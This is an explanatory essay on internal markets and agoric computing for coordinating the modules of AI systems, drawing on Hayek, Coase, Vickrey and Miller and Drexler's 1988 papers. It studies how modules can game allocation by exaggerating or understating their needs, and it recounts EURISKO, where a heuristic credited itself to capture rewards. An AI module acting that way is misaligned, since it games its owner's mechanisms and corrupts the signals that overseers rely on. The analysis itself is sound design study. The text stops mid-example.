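# Internal markets and agoric computing as ways to coordinate the parts of an AI system

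## Prices and commands as ways to share resources

An internal market is a scheme in which the parts of one organisation or system buy from and sell to each other under rules that its owner sets. Firms have used internal markets to divide services between departments, and programmers have used them to divide processor time between programs. They now matter for artificial intelligence because many AI systems consist of several modules, parts that each make some decisions of their own, such as half a dozen language models working on one job for one operator. The modules share limited processor time and memory, and in an internal market, bids and payments determine how much each module gets and which acts next. Whether that is a good idea depends on whether prices lead the modules to serve the whole system, and on whether the modules also learn to profit at its expense.

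Current AI systems could coordinate much better. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites 2025 tests by Cemri and colleagues in which systems of several language models failed on 41 to 87 per cent of their tasks because the models worked at cross purposes, lost context when handing over work, or checked the work badly. Newer models may do better, but human organisations have long had similar difficulties.

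In an AI system that writes software, a search module might draft possible fixes for a fault while a test module tries them out, and both need the same processors. The owner can divide processor time by command, with a controller that gathers what it can about the modules' needs and assigns the hours, or by price, with each module buying as many hours as it finds worth the money. Shops and factories face the same choice. In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) gave the example of a department store, where the management may assign each section its space or let the sections bid for it.

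### The case for prices and the case for firms

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument for prices in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He wrote that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if one mind had every relevant fact about resources, wants and methods, but no mind does. The facts that matter from day to day are scattered among people on the spot, who know that a machine is idle or that a ship is about to sail half empty. These facts are hard to convey to a central office, because the statistics it receives lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that the people who have the knowledge should make the decisions, and that prices let them fit their plans to everyone else's. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody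 has found a new use for the metal.

Hayek also argued that even a single controlling mind with all the data for a small economy would not work through every relation between ends and means each time something changed. It would give each scarce resource a number representing its importance in the whole plan, and consult those numbers when making small adjustments. By this reasoning, a central controller in a computer system would still calculate with something like prices, even if nobody paid them.

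Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask how much of Hayek's argument for decentralization still holds once AI can record knowledge that used to stay in people's heads. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, each with an asset that is useless without that manager's local knowledge. If the knowledge cannot be transferred, the managers should own the assets, because ownership raises their return on the effort of learning local conditions. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, coordination becomes the main consideration. Central ownership is then sure to be better when λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which joint direction of the two assets raises the return on a manager's investment, and α is the share of that return that the manager could earn without headquarters. With α at one half, this condition holds when joint direction multiplies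 the return by more than 2.5.

Software modules can probably transfer their knowledge more easily than shopkeepers can. Imas and colleagues point out that copies of one model can give each other their complete working state, while a person can pass on only a summary. Hayek's argument is therefore weaker for a system of identical copies than for one that combines different makers' models, whose inner workings the controller cannot read.

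Coase had asked why firms exist at all if prices coordinate production so well. Inside a firm, a workman moves from one department to another because somebody orders him to, not because a price has changed. Coase's answer was that using a market costs something. Traders have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employee instead signs one contract, agreeing to obey directions within certain limits. Commands have costs too, which rise as the firm grows and the person in charge makes more mistakes. A firm will therefore tend to expand until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as leaving that transaction to the market or to another firm. Coase added in a note that a businessman who arranges relations between his departments is doing something that prices could do. Some firms do set transfer prices, which one division charges another.

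The same trade-off applies within a machine. *Alignment as Institutional Design*, a 2026 preprint, uses Coase's reasoning to explain why a designer should not make every parameter (every adjustable number in a neural network) a separate trader. Competition uses computation to signal demand, measure performance and update the allocation. A module's boundary should fall where one more step of coordination inside it uses as many resources as one more step of competition outside. Central control also uses resources. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) classes keeping several models in step, and repeatedly sending each of them the same context, as an internal transaction cost.

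### One hundred hours

Suppose the owner of the software system has 100 hours of processor time to share. Each extra hour is worth less to a module than the one before. One more hour is worth 10 − 0.1x units to the search module when it has x hours, and 8 − 0.1y units to the test module when it has y hours. The owner counts both modules' units equally and wants the largest total value.

A planner who knows both formulas gives out hours until the last one is worth the same in either place:

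10 − 0.1x = 8 − 0.1(100 − x), so x = 60 and y = 40.

The last hour is then worth 4 units to each module, and moving hours between them cannot raise the total of 660 units, with 420 from the search module and 240 from the test module.

An owner who knows neither formula can announce a price instead. At a price of 3, the search module requests 70 hours and the test module 50, which is 20 too many. At a price of 5, they request 50 and 30, and 20 hours go unused. At 4, they request 60 and 40, which is the planner's split. The owner has found it using only total demand, a small example of Hayek's economy of knowledge.

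This works if the modules report honestly. If the search module falsely claims that an hour is worth 12 − 0.1x to it, the claimed values balance at a price of 5, with 70 hours for the search module and 30 for the test module. The search module's last hour is really worth only 3 to it, but would have been worth 5 to the test module. The total value falls from 660 to 650.

Whether the search module gains from the claim depends on what it pays. If the hours are free, the ten extra hours raise the value it gets from 420 to 455, a gain of 35 units, while the test module loses 45. If it pays the price in something it values, the claim leaves it worse off. It pays 350 instead of the 240 it would have paid after an honest claim, and its net gain drops from 180 to 105. The ten extra hours cost 50 and bring in 35, and each of the other sixty costs one unit more.

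But payment gives a module a reason to *understate* its needs. If the search module claims 6 − 0.1x, it gets 40 hours at a price of 2 and ends with a net gain of 240, which is 60 more than it gets by being honest. The system's total falls to 620, lower than it was with the exaggeration. William Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, described this problem for a public agency that buys and sells a commodity. He showed that when there are few enough traders to move the price, each has a reason to understate its demand or supply.

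Vickrey's remedy was to make each trader's terms depend on what the others report. In the example, the search module would pay the value that the test module loses because the search module takes part. On its own, the test module would use 80 hours, after which another hour is worth nothing to it. If the search module reports honestly, the test module gets only 40 hours. The 40 hours it loses would have been worth 80 units to it, so the search module pays 80 units. The table gives the search module's result for each claim, assuming the test module always reports honestly.

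| Search module's claim | Hours it gets | Net gain if hours are free | Net gain at a single price | Net gain under Vickrey's charge | Total for the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − 0.1x (true) | 60 | 420 | 180 | 340 | 660 |
| 12 − 0.1x | 70 | 455 | 105 | 330 | 650 |
| 6 − 0.1x | 40 | 320 | 240 | 300 | 620 |

Only Vickrey's charge makes the true claim the best of the three for the search module. Vickrey doubted that a state could ever fully justify the scheme, because the agency would pay suppliers more than it took from customers and taxes would have to cover the gap. He also saw that it would reward mergers. If the two modules bid as one, they would pay nothing, since nobody else would lose hours to them.

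### Two kinds of auction

Often a shared resource, such as the right to act next or the use of a particular machine for the night, cannot be divided. *Discovering Auctions* (2021) presents the question of how such a resource gets its price as the starting point for the economists Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, who won the 2020 Nobel prize in economics for their work on auctions.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder who offers its full value for the item gains nothing by winning, so everyone bids less, by an amount that depends on their guesses about the other bidders. Vickrey showed that if there are N bidders and each one's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each should bid (N − 1)/N of its value, which is half with two bidders and nine tenths with ten.

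In a second-price auction, or Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Truthful bidding is safe here, and the proof takes two lines:

- If the best rival bid is below your value, a truthful bid wins at that rival bid, and no other bid could win for less.
- If the best rival bid is above your value, a truthful bid loses, and any bid that won would cost more than the item is worth to you.

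A bidder in a second-price auction doesn't need to predict its rivals' bids, which suits simple programs. When the bidders' values for an item are drawn from the same distribution, first-price and second-price auctions both give it to the bidder who values it most and bring the seller the same price on average. Modules built for different work rarely have the same distribution, and in that case a first-price auction can give the item to a bidder who values it less, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) explains.

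The proof for the second-price rule assumes that the bidder knows what the item is worth to it, and it covers only one item at a time. The Academy warns that bidders may be tempted to hold back demand and collude when several related items are on sale. According to lecture notes from Cornell Tech, the winner also has to trust the seller's word about the second-highest bid. In an internal market the seller is usually the owner, so trust is easier to arrange than among strangers.

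### Informing and motivating

A price does two jobs in the 100-hour example, and it can do one without the other. It gives the modules information. At a price of 4, the search module can work out that a sixty-first hour would do more good elsewhere, although it has no information about the test module. The price also gives them an incentive, because a module that has to pay loses by exaggerating its needs. Hayek thought the information was more important. In a 1978 passage quoted in *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler's (1988) proposal for software whose parts trade with each other, he remarked that prices guide people in "not so much how to act, but what to do".

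A price can inform modules even if nobody pays it. If both modules cared only about the total of 660, the owner could post a price of 4, ask them to act as though an hour cost that much, and never move any money. Neither would have a reason to lie. But a price motivates a module only if the module values the credits it pays. If the owner refills every budget each morning regardless of spending, a module again loses nothing by exaggerating. Informing and motivating are still linked, because the price is calculated from the modules' reports. If modules have a reason to mislead and payment doesn't restrain them, the posted price will be misleading.

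How much a system must motivate its modules depends on goal divergence, the extent to which the modules pursue ends other than the owner's. Goal divergence is common in firms. Imas and colleagues describe how a team of twenty, split into subteams, drifts towards each group's own aims, and they treat this drift as one limit on a firm's size. In their illustrative model, output per member is highest at a size of 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, where c measures how well the members coordinate. The best size is 6 when c is 0.75 and 16.5 when c is 0.9, and there is no limit once c passes 1. They call the formula a little ad hoc, and it is more useful for showing the direction of the effect than for predicting a number. They suggest that copies of a single model might escape the drift because they pursue a common objective, but they leave it to experiment whether c will ever pass 1 for AI systems.

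Modules can bid honestly and still have goals that differ from the owner's. Suppose training has rewarded the search module for the number of fixes it drafts, so that it values an hour at 10 − 0.1x when that hour is worth only 6 − 0.1x to the owner. The module reports its values honestly, and the price of 4 gives it 60 hours. The owner would have wanted it to have 40, and loses 40 units of value as a result. Vickrey's charge would not help, since it rewards a module for revealing its own values.

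Rent-seeking is a different problem. It means spending effort to capture value that others made instead of making more. The exaggerated claim for free hours is a mild case, in which the search module gained 35 units and the test module lost 45. It would be worse if the search module also used processor time to write a persuasive request. Giving up prices would not eliminate rent-seeking, because a module can lobby a controller for hours as easily as it can game an auction.

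Finally, markets differ in where their money can be spent. In a closed market, one owner has every module and machine, and the credits, as Miller and Drexler put it, circulate inside the system. The owner issues the credits, so the shortfall that troubled Vickrey has no real cost. In the 100-hour example, his charges bring in 160 credits where a single price would bring in 400, but no taxpayer has to cover the difference. However, credits that buy nothing outside the system motivate a module only if the owner has built it to pursue them. In an open market, modules serve different owners and can spend their money elsewhere, so payments have real consequences, but the modules' goals also diverge from the start. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) uses the word "permeability" for the extent to which events inside and outside a market of AI agents can affect each other, and argues that no such market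 can be completely sealed and still be useful to people.

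## The agoric open systems proposal of 1988

Mark Miller of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and Eric Drexler of MIT proposed markets inside computers in three 1988 papers. *Markets and Computation* gives the general scheme. The two companion papers work out the scheme's auctions and rents and compare markets with other systems in which programs compete. The word "agoric" comes from the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place.

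In an interview published by Agoric, a company he later helped to found, Miller traced the idea to a conversation with Drexler about object-oriented programming, a style in which each part of a program keeps its data out of reach of the others. Drexler said this resembled Hayek's argument that property rights let people make separate plans without upsetting each other's, because each person knows which resources are theirs alone. Both men were thinking about computers many orders of magnitude more powerful than those of 1988, and believed central planning would not work at that scale.

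### What each object owns

Miller and Drexler call the traders "objects". An object is any program that keeps its own data and communicates with others by sending messages, so it might be a short routine, a large database or, today, a language model.

Encapsulation is the programming term for isolating one object from another, and an agoric system extends it to information, access and resources. Objects cannot read or alter each other's contents, since otherwise they could steal valuable code and could not rely on each other's behaviour. An object can contact another only if it created that object, if its own creator gave it the connection, or if an object that already had the connection passed it on. Each object owns its memory and processor time, which it can sell, and pays for whatever it uses.

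Several programming languages of the time already protected information and access. The proposal added trade in resources. Round-robin scheduling, a common way of sharing a processor, shows the problem this was meant to address. It gives every running process an equal turn. If two programs run one process each, each program gets half of the processor. If one of them starts eight more processes, its share rises to nine tenths and the other's falls to one tenth. *Markets and Computation* likens a processor shared this way to a commons, which users with differing interests will overuse.

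Charging for resources also helps programmers. Encapsulation already lets them use an object without knowing how it works inside, and a price lets them take its running costs into account without that knowledge.

### One request and its bill

Suppose a user asks the software-writing system to repair a fault, and the request includes access to an expense account with 80 credits in it. The search module spends 10 credits on processor time while it drafts a repair. It then sends the draft to the test module, along with access to the account. Testing uses 25 credits of processor time and 5 of memory. The test module adds a royalty of 4 credits for its programmer, and the search module adds 6 for its own. The user gets a repair and a bill for 50 credits, of which 40 go to the owner of the machine and 10 to the two programmers.

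The figures are invented, but the travelling account comes from *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988). Under the paper's starting rule, objects pass on their costs and make no profit or loss. To earn a royalty, an object draws its fee from the client's account and pays its own expenses from another. To limit its bill, a client can open a new account with a limited sum, though this may cut off useful work before it is finished. The client can also send a shadow account, which passes charges through and keeps a running total.

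Royalties for each use were meant to change how people sell software. If programs were sold outright, the buyer of a small program built from five sophisticated ones would have to cover the price of all five, even if only one interested them. With a charge for each use, the buyer would pay only for the parts that ran. This depends on preventing users from copying the software, so Miller and Drexler suggested running valuable programs on remote, guarded machines, or in sealed boxes that would erase their decryption keys if anyone tried to open them.

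### Processor time and rising bids

Processor time is awkward to auction because a program has to be running to bid, and it cannot run until it has won. Drexler and Miller compare the problem to selling "wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". A program can leave a sealed bid before it goes to sleep, but if the price stays above that bid, the program never runs and so never learns that it should offer more. Their solution is a bid that rises by itself. They picture an auction house full of escalators, which works as follows:

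1. A program that wants to run leaves a starting bid on one of the escalators, along with access to an expense account. Each escalator raises all of its bids at its own fixed rate. One stands still, for programs that want a fixed bid.
2. At the start of each time slice, the auction house compares the top bids on all the escalators and runs the program with the highest.
3. That program pays the second-highest bid.
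4. If its account cannot cover its own bid, it does not run, and the auction house enters whatever the account holds as a fixed bid.

Miller and Drexler chose the second-price rule so that programs would not have to guess their rivals' bids. But a program that loses one slice of processor time can win a later, cheaper one, so it still has to choose strategically among the escalators, which raise its bid at different rates while it waits.

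That choice determines the program's share of the processor. If the price of a slice stays near P, a bid that starts at zero and rises by R per slice takes about P/R slices to reach the price. A program that bids again after every run therefore gets roughly R/P of the processor. With ten programs whose bids all rise by 2 credits per slice, the price settles near 20, and each program gets a tenth of the processor. If an eleventh joins with bids that rise by 5, the price goes to about 25, the newcomer gets a fifth, and the others get 8 per cent each. The price is close to the sum of the rates because the waiting bids together grow by that sum in every slice, and the programs eventually spend all that they bid.

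If every program puts a bid of zero on the fastest escalator, the auction behaves exactly like a round robin. A program can still take a larger share by starting more processes, but it now pays for each time slice they use. Programs that can wait pay less, because a slowly rising bid tends to win when the price dips, while a fast-rising bid wins at the current price.

To guarantee that every program with enough money would eventually run, even if demand never fell, Drexler and Miller also proposed a cap on starting bids. Once a bid on the fastest escalator has risen past the cap, no newcomer can get ahead of it, and only a limited number of programs are already ahead. Drexler and Miller left open how to set the cap and how many escalators there should be.

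### Memory for rent

Programs constantly create objects they later stop needing, and a computer runs short of memory unless something removes them. Programmers call this removal garbage collection. The usual methods keep an object as long as a program in use can still reach it through a chain of references.

Drexler and Miller would have objects pay rent instead. A landlord takes bids for blocks of memory, accepts them from the highest down, and stops at the first one that is too large for the space left. Every tenant then pays the price per unit in that failed bid. No single request may exceed about one per cent of the memory, so with enough demand at least 99 per cent stays in use. Each tenant also names a price at which it would leave, and a newcomer that bids more can take its space unless the tenant raises that price. The scheme works best with many small tenants, because a tenant large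 enough to change the rent would gain by understating its demand, as the search module did with the 100 hours.

An object that others use often can pay rent out of its fees. An object that others need but seldom use, such as one with plans for an asteroid impact, charges its clients a retainer. An object that nobody wants earns neither fees nor retainers, and the landlord evicts it when its money runs out.

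Rent also removes a kind of garbage that is hard to detect across company boundaries. Suppose object A on one company's computer refers to B on a second company's, B refers to C on a third's, and C refers back to A. Nobody needs any of them, but each company keeps its own object because an outside object still refers to it. The companies could expose the loop by moving all three objects onto one machine, but then one company could read the others' objects. Rent removes the loop without any company having to know about it. If each object has 30 credits and owes 10 a day, the three have 90 between them and lose 30 a day. Billing each other doesn't change the total, so after three days the credits are gone and the landlords evict them.

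Retainers are harder to get right when an object has several clients, because each client would rather let the others pay. Equal shares don't solve this, because some clients can combine to pay less. If three clients split a rent of 30, each pays 10. If two of them connect through a go-between that counts as one client, they pay 7.50 each and the third pays 15.

Drexler and Miller's answer, the dividend algorithm, treats a retainer as an investment. Each client reports how often it expects to use the object and pays a share of the retainer in proportion. Later, every use carries a surcharge, equal to the retainer divided by the total of the reported uses, and the clients receive the surcharges as dividends in proportion to what they paid in. In their example, the retainer is 10, one client will use the object five times, and the other clients report five uses between them, which is accurate.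 The first client's result depends on its report:

| Uses the client reports | Share of the retainer | Surcharges on its five uses | Dividends it receives | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 (true) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 7.50 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 6.25 |

The client does best by telling the truth, but only because the others' total is accurate. This guarantee is weaker than that of Vickrey's charge, under which a truthful report is best whatever the others say. A client that knew how the other reports were wrong could profit by slanting its own, although Drexler and Miller thought clients would seldom know enough to try. They also noted that an object could embezzle the dividends, so they expected most objects to use standard versions of these rules, supplied with the programming environment, that could recognise and trust each other.

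The weakest part of the memory scheme is its emergency procedure. If an object's clients cannot pay a retainer, they send alerts to their own clients, and so on until the alerts reach an object with money. This can take longer than the landlord's notice period, so the landlord may evict an object that is still in use. Drexler and Miller regarded this delay as the procedure's greatest problem. They published code for the procedure in an appendix, noting that nobody had run it.

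### Agents for simple objects

Most objects would be too simple to do this bargaining themselves, so *Markets and Computation* gives them business agents, which are other objects that decide what to buy and at what price. An object's programmer can let the programming environment choose the agent, and many objects can share one agent and its costs.

One example is an agent for lookup tables. A program can store a table in several ways, some saving memory and others saving time, and the programmer normally picks one in advance. An agent could instead supply a trial table that records how the program uses it, then replace it with a kind better suited to that use. If memory later became more expensive relative to processor time, the agent could replace the table again, without any change to the program.

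Miller and Drexler let an object employ an agent to select other agents, and they avoid an endless chain of selectors by giving each object a fixed one when it is created. Objects with poor selectors would tend to lose out to their competitors. Selectors would judge agents by reputation. Miller and Drexler prefer lists of good traders to lists of bad ones, because a trader on a bad list can come back under a new name. A newcomer without a reputation could post a bond, which it would forfeit for poor work.

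Miller and Drexler had some evidence that markets can work well with simple traders. In Vernon Smith's laboratory markets, people who knew nothing of each other's preferences, and could only make and accept bids, quickly arrived at the prices that economic theory considers optimal. Spencer Star ran similar markets with simple programs as the traders and found comparable efficiency. But the traders in these experiments exchanged abstract tokens, so the results did not test the harder task of judging whether another program has done good work.

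### Firms of objects and markets with one owner

Each payment itself uses processor time and memory, so *Markets and Computation* divides transactions by size. The smallest don't justify even simple accounting. Medium-sized ones justify accounting, which helps with planning, but not negotiation, and only large ones justify both. Small objects will therefore group into "firms" that share their income by a rule that takes little computation, for the reason Coase gave for human firms. The paper calls the result "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Drexler and Miller would have applied their rent system to a whole programming system that managed its own data cells, but not to a program's smallest cells.

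Miller and Drexler proposed two ways to reduce the accounting overhead of small traders. In the first, an ordinary scheduler could buy processor time in bulk for many small processes, check at random moments which one was running, and charge that one for the average interval between checks. Most runs would go unrecorded, but each process would pay the right amount on average. The second, suggested by Terry Stanley, was to keep only rough statistics while the computer was busy, then replay the work with full accounting when processor time was cheap, so that the objects could make better choices the next day.

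If one person owns the machine and all the objects, the 50 credits paid for the repair go back to that person. The owner has used some computation on bookkeeping and gained information. For example, an object can use the price of memory to decide whether to keep a result or recompute it. If recomputing costs 4 credits and the result is requested three times a minute, storing it is worth up to 12 credits a minute, and the object should delete it if the rent is higher.

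Miller and Drexler argued that prices can improve on fixed priorities even among cooperative programs. Their example uses Enterprise, a scheduler by Thomas Malone and colleagues in which machines bid for tasks by estimating how soon they could finish, with no money involved. Suppose a theorem prover has priority over a simulation, and both run faster on the better of two machines, but the simulation gains far more from it. Enterprise gives the better machine to the theorem prover. In a market, the simulation would offer very little for the other machine, so that machine's price would fall until the theorem prover preferred it.

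Malone had also suggested that computer markets could avoid much of the overhead of human ones, because programmers can build traders that don't take advantage of each other. Miller and Drexler accepted this for programs that come from a single author or team and do not evolve, but rejected it for programs by many authors and for programs that evolve with market success as the only test. A trained module seems to fall between these cases, because it can have a single owner and still pursue goals other than its owner's.

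### Property, predation and EURISKO

The third paper, Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* (1988), is about what kinds of behaviour survive under different rules. It starts from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which pairs of programs repeatedly played a game that rewarded cheating in any single round. The winning program cooperated at first and then copied its opponent's last move. Programs that cheated did well only while there were others they could easily exploit, and then died out.

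Miller and Drexler argue that in nature an animal can take what it needs by force, so evolution favours better teeth and better armour. Trees put much of their growth into trunks to shade their neighbours. In a computational market, encapsulation makes theft impossible, whereas human law can only punish it. An object can get something from another only by offering something in return, and sellers compete by serving buyers better. Identities can't be forged either, so reputations have value. Fraud is still possible, and Miller and Drexler expected the successful strategy to be "productive and wary".

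EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, had no such rules. It explored subjects such as war games and chip design using heuristics, rules of thumb that it could rewrite as it ran. Some heuristics scored others for interestingness, and those with higher scores got more processor time. During one run, a judging heuristic reached the top score by listing itself as a creator of whatever heuristics had scored well. This is rent-seeking, since the heuristic was credited for work to which it had added nothing.

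Lenat responded by adjusting the heuristics by hand and putting some of the judges where EURISKO could not change them. *Comparative Ecology* argues that this works only if every judge is protected from change, which would stop the system from improving its own judgement. Forbidding heuristics from rewarding themselves would not be enough either, because heuristics that paid kickbacks to a favourable judge would spread.

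Miller and Drexler proposed replacing the scores with credits under credit conservation, the rule that payments between modules neither create nor destroy money. A judge can raise a score without giving anything up, but it can pay only credits that it has. A group of heuristics that praise each other would earn nothing from outside while still paying for processor time, so it would run out of credits like the three objects in the loop. New credits would come from people, who would pay for end results and leave the heuristics to divide the income.

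Objects that run out of credits lose their memory and processor time, so those that remain will be the ones that earn credits, whatever they pursue. The argument therefore does not require objects to want credits, which partly answers the worry that credits with no outside use cannot motivate anything. But the objects that remain will be good at whatever the owner pays for. If the owner pays for each draft repair, the system will fill with objects that produce drafts, and credit conservation will not prevent this.

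The paper lists other problems that enforcing property rights does not solve, including monopoly, booms and slumps, and services that benefit everyone whether or not they pay. Nobody had run a version of EURISKO with conserved credits, and the paper describes many of its points as hypotheses to test by building agoric systems and opening them to outsiders.

### Why nobody had built one

Miller and Drexler thought they had to explain why computational markets, an obvious idea with great potential, had gone unused, since people might have tried them and found that they didn't work well. Their main answer in *Markets and Computation* is that programmers had not needed markets yet, because better languages and tools had let one person, or a small team whose members trusted each other, manage larger and larger programs. Markets show their advantages only in large and varied systems. In a small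 system the accounting uses more resources than it saves, so a small demonstration could not show their value. Big research networks also served universities and government, where people who shared useful software gained reputation and did not need royalties.

There was also no programming language for open networks that let programs own and trade processor time and memory. Miller said in the interview with Agoric that the papers had assumed secure electronic money without working out how to make it. Miller and Drexler still expected markets to become worthwhile as networks grew and as automated programming brought in "programmers" that could at first plan and understand very little.

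## Markets for computer time, from Spawn to Google's clusters

People used markets to share computers before 1988. In 1968 Ivan Sutherland described a futures market in blocks of time on a PDP-1, a computer that served one user at a time. Its users ran the market by hand. Other researchers in the late 1960s worked out automatic pricing for computers with many simultaneous users. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues recount in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (2005) that this work soon stopped. Most of those computers had a single owner and cooperative users, so complicated pricing brought little benefit.

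### Spawn's auctions and sponsors

In *Spawn*, Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) describe what they call the first working economy spread across a network of computers. They built it at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto to use workstations that sat idle for much of the day. People away from their machines sold computer time to people with large computations to run. The experiments used Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate an average from many random trials. Halving the error takes four times as many trials, and the trials are independent, so a simulation can use as many machines as its budget allows.

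Spawn sells an idle workstation's time in slices, each usually a minute long in the experiments on real machines. While one program runs, an auction collects sealed bids for the next slice and sells it at the last moment under the second-price rule, so a lone bidder pays nothing. The winner has the whole machine, and when its slice ends it can stay for as long as it pays the going price. Waldspurger and colleagues added this right because Spawn could not restart a stopped program or move it to another machine, so a program that lost its place lost its work.

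Parts of one simulation often bid for the same machine, so Spawn lets a program name others as friendly and ignores their bids when setting the price it pays. Vickrey had noticed that bidders who merge pay less under his auction rules. The lower price seems harmless in Spawn if the friendly programs really belong to one user, because that user still pays for whatever outsiders lose by being outbid.

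Programs get their money from sponsors. A root manager at the top of each simulation receives money at a steady rate and splits it among the subtasks it has started, which can start and fund subtasks of their own. A manager decides only what fraction each subtask gets, so Spawn has the credit conservation that Miller and Drexler wanted for EURISKO. When prices are low, a simulation's money buys time on many machines and the tree of subtasks grows. When prices rise, the tree shrinks. In Acore, an earlier programming language, sponsors instead handed out "ticks" that always bought the same amount of computation, however busy the computers were.

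System administrators negotiated each user's funding outside the market, but users could also earn money by selling time on their own workstations.

### How money became processor time

Spawn used idle machines fairly well. With minute-long slices on up to nine workstations, a simulation completed about 90 per cent of the trials that the same machines could have run without Spawn. Doubling the length of the slices reduced the loss to 7.6 per cent. Most of the loss came from detailed record-keeping and from loading every program from one file server.

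Waldspurger and colleagues also wanted each user's share of processor time to match their share of the money. In a simulated network of 64 machines, three tasks with funding in the ratio 3:2:1 received time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. With 36 machines and funding in the ratio 10:5:1, the time ratio was 12.11:4.68:1, so the best-funded task got 68 per cent of the time with 62.5 per cent of the money.

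Funding also worked as a form of priority. On six real machines, the experimenters ran two tasks funded at $0.01 and $0.02 a second, then added a third funded at $0.07. The third task won its first slice after 155 seconds. It then received about 60 per cent of the processing until shortly after its funding stopped, compared with the 70 per cent its funding implied.

The average price is easy to predict, because the tasks spend what they receive. If $0.06 enters the system each second and six machines are for sale, a second on each machine should cost $0.01. The measured averages were close to such predictions, although prices varied by about 14 per cent around them:

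| Network | Money entering per second | Predicted price per machine per second | Average price | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 workstations | $0.06 | $0.0100 | $0.0098 | $0.0013 |
| 12 workstations | $0.06 | $0.0050 | $0.0049 | $0.0007 |
| 64 simulated machines | $12 | $0.1875 | $0.1879 | $0.0266 |

Prices also responded to demand. When a new task doubled the money entering a network of six machines, the price doubled from $0.0033 to $0.0067 within a few rounds of auctions. Time on faster machines cost more, though not exactly in proportion to their speed. Time on a workstation that ran the simulations 1.4 times as fast as another sold for about 1.7 times the price.

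In larger networks each machine exchanged messages with only four neighbours, so a machine's price could stay low because information about it did not reach distant bidders. Prices evened out when managers funded only the subtasks running on the cheapest machines, but the machines' total revenues took longer to even out as the network grew. Revenues differed by about 13 per cent after 25 slices with 16 machines, and still differed by about 25 per cent after 50 slices with 64.

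The other difficulty was that the auction itself made prices fluctuate. Waldspurger and colleagues studied a single machine whose three bidders raised their bids by $1, $2 and $3 each round, much as the escalators in *Incentive Engineering* would have done. The average price was $6, the sum of the three rates, but individual prices ranged from $3 to $8. Changing how the auction broke ties altered the size of the swings. Over a long run, the bidders won time slices in the ratio 3.43:2:1, close to the ratio of their funding, but the ratio varied widely over shorter periods.

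This led Waldspurger and colleagues to propose dropping the auction. If bidding only brings each task's share of time close to its share of funding, the machine can divide its time in that proportion directly. The price is then stable, and tasks don't have to bid.

### Shares that users can save

Fixed shares have a weakness too. Kevin Lai gives an example in *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* (2005). Alice has twice Bob's share of a processor because she normally has twice as many queries to answer. When she is only running background maintenance and Bob has a client waiting, she still gets two thirds of the processor. She could lower her share, but she has no reason to.

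Lai would instead give Alice twice Bob's income in credits and let both save. Each user's share of the processor at any moment is their bid divided by the total of all bids. Alice now has a reason to bid little for maintenance, because she can spend the credits later on her own clients. The scheme still has no auction. It improves on fixed shares by letting users spend more when they need the processor most.

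Lai tested the idea by simulating ten users of one processor, whose tasks had different values and deadlines. Users who honestly gave each task a weight equal to its value did well without a market, even under heavy load. Users who claimed the maximum weight for everything did equally well under light load. Under heavy load, their total benefit fell to zero, because the processor worked on many tasks at once and finished none in time. A market in which users could save credits brought the benefit back to the honest users' level.

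In this simulation, the market therefore only made up for dishonesty, and would not have helped modules that shared the owner's goal and weighted their tasks honestly. Lai gave the market's users a fixed rule of paying more for more valuable tasks. He did not test whether a user could have done better with another rule, so the result is stronger evidence that honest bids are useful than that the market produces them.

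### Wellman's equilibrium prices

In 1993 Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan proposed calculating prices instead of having buyers compete for each slice of time. *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* presents WALRAS, a system in which each agent submits a demand curve for each good, showing how much it would buy at every price. The system finds the price at which demand for a good equals supply. Agents then revise their curves for other goods, and the process repeats until no agent wants to change anything. It is sure to settle if a rise in one good's price never reduces demand for another. Wellman tried it on two shippers who each had to move ten units of cargo and shared one congested link. When they split the average cost of the links they used, the total cost was 1,143 units. When he added carriers that charged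 the cost of moving the last unit, the total fell to the minimum, 1,136. The shippers had been overusing the shared link because each paid for only part of the congestion it caused.

Wellman's condition for settling is hard to meet in computing, because a program usually needs memory on the same machines as its processors. When memory becomes expensive, the program buys less of both. Google's engineers faced this problem when they designed a market for whole clusters, which are large groups of machines in one place.

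### Google's auction for cluster capacity

*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2009) describes an experimental market among Google's engineering teams. Google had been selling capacity at fixed prices. As in other large systems, an operator who sets quotas by hand needs a lot of information about each team, and some clusters end up crowded while others are half empty.

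Google gave teams "budget dollars", which they could use to buy long-term quotas of processors, memory or disk in a particular cluster from the company or from each other. A team's bid listed bundles that would suit it equally well, such as the same mix of processors and memory in either of two clusters, and the most it would pay. Teams could also offer to sell their quotas.

Google set a reserve price for each good by multiplying its cost by a number that rose with use. The number was above one in overused clusters, and rose much more steeply between 80 and 99 per cent of capacity than between 15 and 40 per cent. A clock auction, in which prices rise in steps until demand no longer exceeds supply, then set the final prices. A simple program bid for each team, so teams did not have to attend.

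Suppose, with invented figures, that the company has 100 units to sell in crowded cluster A at a reserve price of 4, and 300 in quiet cluster B at 2. Each of three teams wants 100 units:

- The email team needs cluster A and would pay up to 700.
- The maps team also needs A, but would pay only 450.
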